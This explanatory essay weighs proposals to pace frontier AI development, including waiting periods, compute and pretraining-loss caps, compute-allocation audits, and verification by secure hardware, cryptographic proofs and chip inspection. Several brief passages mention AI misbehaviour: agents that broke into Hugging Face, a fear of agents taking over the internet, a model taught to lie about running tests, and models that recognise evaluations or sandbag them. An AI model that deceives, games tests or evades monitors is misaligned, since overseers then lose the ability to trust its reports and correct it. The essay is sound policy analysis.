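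Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all welcomed the plan within days, but none of the three named a limit in his reply, and only Altman made a commitment, which also concerned evaluators. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) adds that Altman told staff OpenAI was considering slowing down, and that the company had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards.

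Amodei turned to legislation in the second essay, on 30 November, and listed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI models building better AI models, which then build better ones still. The speed limit is a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to improve the next. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will voluntarily begin with 14 days.

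Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

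### The argument for a joint limit

The argument for agreements to slow development has three premises: AI capabilities are advancing faster than safety work, no company can slow down alone for long, and a joint limit that everyone can verify removes the penalty for slowing down.

To support the first premise, Amodei cites AI's growing role in building AI and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could be able to take over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Some researchers doubt that anything so dramatic is happening. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told Scientific American in June that the increase in AI-written code showed the technology was helpful, and he saw no real cause for concern.

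That reply looks weaker now. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and OpenAI's figures also show a sharp acceleration. But nobody publishes a comparable measure of progress in safety work, so the claim that it is falling behind rests mostly on incidents and the judgment of people in the field.

A slowdown also has to achieve something useful. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considers today's models a rich source of evidence, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He may be right, but his objection to a 2023 pause could still apply. If the worst faults appear only in models much more capable than today's, researchers will use part of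 the extra time to work on less serious ones.

The second premise holds only for long delays. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI has delayed a release and paused training. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls such steps far too small, and supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540, roughly the year or more that Amodei wants. These totals overstate the time gained, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait. The voluntary measure is a trial of the method, and only something like the legal version would gain much time.

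The third premise attracts the most objections, and the most common is competition from China. If the American leaders are six months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese developers keep their old pace, the lead disappears in a year. The Chinese companies might slow as well, because they learn partly from the leaders' published work and copied outputs, but nobody knows by how much. Amodei's answer is to hold China back by other means. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) and agrees that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. This approach works only while the lead and the controls last. A long slowdown would need Chinese participation, and therefore a way to check compliance that neither government has to take on trust. The two countries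 have so far agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents, which is useful but does not provide for inspections.

Other critics question developers' motives. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks why the company that is winning the race should help decide its speed. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that racing to build the biggest model may simply have become a poor sales pitch. According to the blog post on Anthropic's June proposal, the company would keep earning revenue during a pause.

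Karpf's objection has some merit. A company that moved its computers from research to serving customers could even increase its sales during a slowdown. Whether a slowdown also protects the leaders from their rivals depends on the kind of limit. A rule that every company must advance at half speed keeps them in the same order. A ceiling on capability restrains only the companies that have reached it and lets the others catch up, so a leader who wanted to entrench itself should prefer the speed rule. The November essay partly answers Karpf by asking for a law, but the companies would know far more than Congress about when any numerical limit in it would start to constrain development.

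### Why a limit needs disclosure

A company that accepts a ceiling on how capable its models can be has to know that its rivals are staying below it too. It therefore needs to know how capable their unreleased models are, which is among their most closely guarded secrets. In some theoretical models of AI races, knowing rivals' capabilities can also make a close race more dangerous.

A limit on AI self-improvement would be especially hard to verify, because it would depend on knowing how much AI speeds up a company's research. METR assessed this at Anthropic in the autumn, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence so as not to help its rivals. Rivals would need such evidence before agreeing to slow down, but it could also help them develop AI faster.

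OpenAI accepted some of that disadvantage when Pachocki published a measure of progress for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 and for a newer internal model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the measure barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training. The measure improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

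### Choosing what to limit

Training compute is the obvious quantity for an agreement to limit, because laws already use it and a large run is hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 of them for 100 days.

In December, however, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. Outsiders evidently can't work out a developer's compute by looking at its products, so a limit on compute needs verified records.

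Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, so most of its 2026 models probably fall below the threshold in California's and New York's existing laws. The 10²⁵ threshold that Anthropic proposed in June would cover more of them. In a LessWrong forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on watching the largest clusters of chips, since smaller, unwatched clusters may soon be enough. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. That is fair, but a fixed compute limit still permits more capable models every year as training methods improve. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that rules tied to the scale of pretraining would weaken as companies got more from letting models reason at length.

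Pachocki's measure avoids part of this, because it records what pretraining achieved, whatever the compute. Pretraining loss is the average surprise of a model at each token of a text it has not seen:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to this value, so capping either one also caps the other.

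The measure ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures that Kaplan used to show how much this matters. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss between about 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A rule against losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. It could also push developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, the stage that trains models to satisfy their graders.

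Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a company could cheat by building a very capable model that could never write the letter Z. Whenever a Z came next in the test text, $p_i$ would be zero and the loss infinite, so the model would appear incapable and pass under any cap. An auditor would spot that trick, but might have more trouble with an unusual choice of training text or a new way of splitting words into tokens. Companies could also keep discovering better methods during the cap without using them. If the cap then lifted, or one company broke it, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the cap. Larsen and colleagues still favour the cap as a start, provided that a reasonable third party, which Pachocki did not name, rules on disputes.

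A loss limit would also need frequent revision. Suppose companies agreed in 2025 to stop once loss had fallen by another 0.05. That allowance would have lasted 27 months at the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured up to early 2026, but it would last less than four months at the rate since February.

Kaplan would replace the single cap on loss with several measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but a company near the ceiling would have a strong incentive to test its model less thoroughly. Loss is a cruder measure, but it is harder to get wrong through accident or laziness.

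The table compares the candidates. The entries are judgments.

| What the agreement limits | Main attraction | How a company could obey and still race | What others would need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for one training run | Simple, and already in law | Better methods, or many smaller runs | Chip records |
| Pretraining loss | One number, the same whatever the compute | More reinforcement learning | The model's score on a shared hidden text |
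| Capability score | Covers all of training | Weak elicitation, or no test of the best model | The model itself, with testers free to push it |
| Share of compute spent on capability research | Slows new methods as well as new models | Calling capability work safety work | Logs of everything the company's chips do |
| Days before a new model may help build the next | Aims directly at self-improvement | Arguing that a model doesn't advance the frontier | Logs of which models staff and agents use |

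Compute allocation and waiting periods have a strong advantage because they reveal the least about how to build a better model. Anthropic has already published a snapshot of how it divides its compute and expects embedded evaluators to monitor such figures.

### Auditing how a company uses its chips

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out how an audit of compute allocation would run. In their example, a company that isn't pacing spends 66% of its compute on capability research and 19% on customers. With pacing, it cuts capability research to 20% and the customers' share rises to 51%. (This is also why the entrenchment charge has some force.)

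The company first logs every job on its chips: who started it, on which chips, for how long, with what code and data, and which other jobs it launched. Staff and AI classifiers then sort the jobs. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capability work, even if it also helps safety. This strict rule makes it harder to pass off capability work as safety work. Every two weeks or so, the company publishes the totals with short descriptions of perhaps 30 of its other projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. An outside auditor checks what the company publishes against the records.

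Only the auditor sees the code, and the public sees little more than percentages. A rival would learn how intensively the company is developing AI without learning its methods.

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version would be enough in a real slowdown, when companies would have far more to gain by cheating. A company could rent chips elsewhere and leave them out of the log, or label a capability experiment as safety work. They estimate that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company declaring 20% for capability research might be using 26%, which is still far below 66%. An error of that size wouldn't ruin an agreement, but the 6% figure is an estimate for a system that nobody has built at full scale.

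They also want the figures reported in documents that carry penalties for lying, first in the safety framework that California requires and later in something like financial accounts. A chief executive who has to sign the figures will probably make sure someone inside the company checks them.

### Showing that a claim is true without showing the secret

An auditor who reads the logs has to be trusted with them. Several technical methods aim to reduce the need for that trust, and most use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one weight in a model changes its fingerprint completely, but nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint. A company can therefore publish a model's fingerprint today and prove later that it hasn't swapped the model for another.

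**Secure hardware.** Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to read or alter. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the program finishes, the chip uses the key to sign a statement, called an attestation, that lists fingerprints of the software, the model and the result. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public records.

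Confidential computing, in which hardware signs a statement attesting to the software it ran, is the most practical of the methods. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips support it, and it usually slows the work only modestly. Its weakness is that the company being checked owns the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used physical access to a server and equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including the attestation keys. A company with such a key could forge a statement about a test that never took place. Cloud customers can mostly trust their provider not to attempt this, but a developer in a close race can't assume the same of a rival. Both sides also have to trust the chip manufacturers, and frontier developers use chips from several.

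**Cryptographic proofs.** A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation was correct while revealing nothing else about it. It needs no trust in the machine's owner or in the chip. The reason it can work at all is that checking a calculation is often much easier than doing it. Most of the work in running a model is multiplying large tables of numbers. If a company says that *A* × *B* = *C*, a checker can pick a random list *r* of zeros and ones and test whether

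$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This check takes far less work than the full multiplication, and a wrong *C* passes at most half the time. A wrong *C* passes 20 independent tries less than once in a million. In this simple form the checker has to see the tables, so a real proof adds cryptography to hide them, which accounts for most of the computation.

Generating these proofs still takes a lot of computing time. In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. A single attempt at AISI's 20-hour cyberattack takes at least 30 million tokens. If each proof covered 2,000 tokens, proving that attempt would take at least 15,000 proofs, or about 156 days on one machine. Faster systems and more machines would help, but frontier models are likely to be much larger. For now, such proofs suit short tests on small models, or a random sample of the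 answers from a long test.

**Inspection of chip use.** The two methods above show that something happened, but verifying a pacing agreement means ruling out hidden activity, such as a secret training run, which requires accounting for the chips. Inspectors could count them, compare their power use with the declared work, and rerun randomly chosen pieces of a training run from saved copies of the model to check for the declared result.

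Random checks are effective against large violations. If 1% of a company's chips were doing undeclared work, inspecting 300 chips at random would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so they would miss an undeclared data centre or capacity rented through another company. A run of 10²⁶ operations would be hard to hide this way, but one a tenth of that size would fit on fewer than 3,000 chips over the same 100 days. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that runs below the legal threshold can matter.

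Counting chips and reading power meters require no new science, but placing inspectors in every data centre would be expensive and could expose valuable secrets. Devices that record what a chip is doing without exposing the model's weights are mostly still at the research stage.

### A rival checks one evaluation

Take the developer whose new grader taught its model to lie about running tests. It says that it has fixed the fault, and that the model now makes such false reports in fewer than 1% of tasks. Under an agreement between them, a rival wants to confirm this before releasing a competing model. The developer won't hand over its weights, and the rival won't hand over its questions, because the developer could train on them. With secure hardware, they could proceed like this:

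1. The developer sends the rival the fingerprint of the model. The rival sends back the fingerprint of its test questions, with some random text added so that nobody can guess them. Neither can now change anything unnoticed.
2. Both read and approve the test program, which fixes the tools, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and what the program may release.
3. The developer loads the encrypted weights into the sealed machine. The machine calculates their fingerprint and stops if it doesn't match.
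4. The rival checks an attestation that the machine is running the approved program, then sends its questions, encrypted so that only this machine can read them.
5. The machine runs the test, releases only "below 1%" or "not below 1%", signs the result together with all the fingerprints, and erases the rest.
6. The rival checks the signature.

If the hardware is sound, the rival learns that the declared model passed the declared test, but nothing about the new grader and very little about the model's other abilities. This takes little more computing than an ordinary test, and lawyers and engineers would probably need longer to agree on the program than the machine would need to run it.

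A more troublesome gap is that the developer might serve customers a different model without the rival knowing. Ruling this out would require the machines that serve customers to attest the same fingerprint, but companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and even harmless rounding changes the fingerprint. The developer and its rival would have to agree in advance on which versions count, and test each of them.

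The test might also be too weak to reveal what the model can do. The model could recognise the test and behave well, or the developer could have trained it to do badly on anything that looked like a dangerous-capability test. Even if the sealed machine worked correctly, it would then attest to a misleading score. To test the model more thoroughly, a rival would need to adapt its prompts to the model's answers, and every answer it saw would reveal more about the model.

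The result also does not rule out a second, more capable model in another building. That possibility hardly matters for a claim about one fault, but it is the most important concern when verifying a limit on capability, and no test of a declared model can exclude it.

The machine's location is also a problem, because the developer could tamper with it if it were in the developer's building, and the rival could attack it to steal the weights if it were in the rival's. Keeping it under guard at an independent evaluator would be fairer to both, but would make the evaluator an even better target for thieves. Perhaps the most workable compromise is for the evaluator to buy the machine, install it at the developer, and keep someone in the room with it.

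The table sets out how far each method could take a pacing agreement at the end of 2026.

| Method | Cost | Maturity | What it fails to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited compute logs | Staff time and a trusted auditor | A detailed proposal, and one company's published snapshot | That the log includes every chip |
| Secure hardware | Modest slowdown | On sale, but open to physical attack | That the company has no other model |
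| Cryptographic proofs | Very high for large models | Demonstrated on much smaller models | That the test was any good |
| Chip inspection | High: inspectors and access to every site | Counting is possible now; most monitoring devices are still research | What happens on chips nobody declared |

Audited logs and chip inspections would probably be enough to verify a limit on the largest training runs, since such runs are difficult to hide. A limit on self-improvement is harder to verify, because much of the relevant work is done in experiments too small for an inspector to notice from outside.

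Anthropic's 14-day wait would make a reasonable first trial because little depends on it. An evaluator inside the company could search the job logs for research tasks that used the new model before the wait ended. Dean and Larsen think the same records that track compute allocation could be used to verify such delays. If OpenAI adopted a similar wait and allowed a similar search, each company could check whether the other had kept this minor commitment before having to rely on it to keep a more important one.
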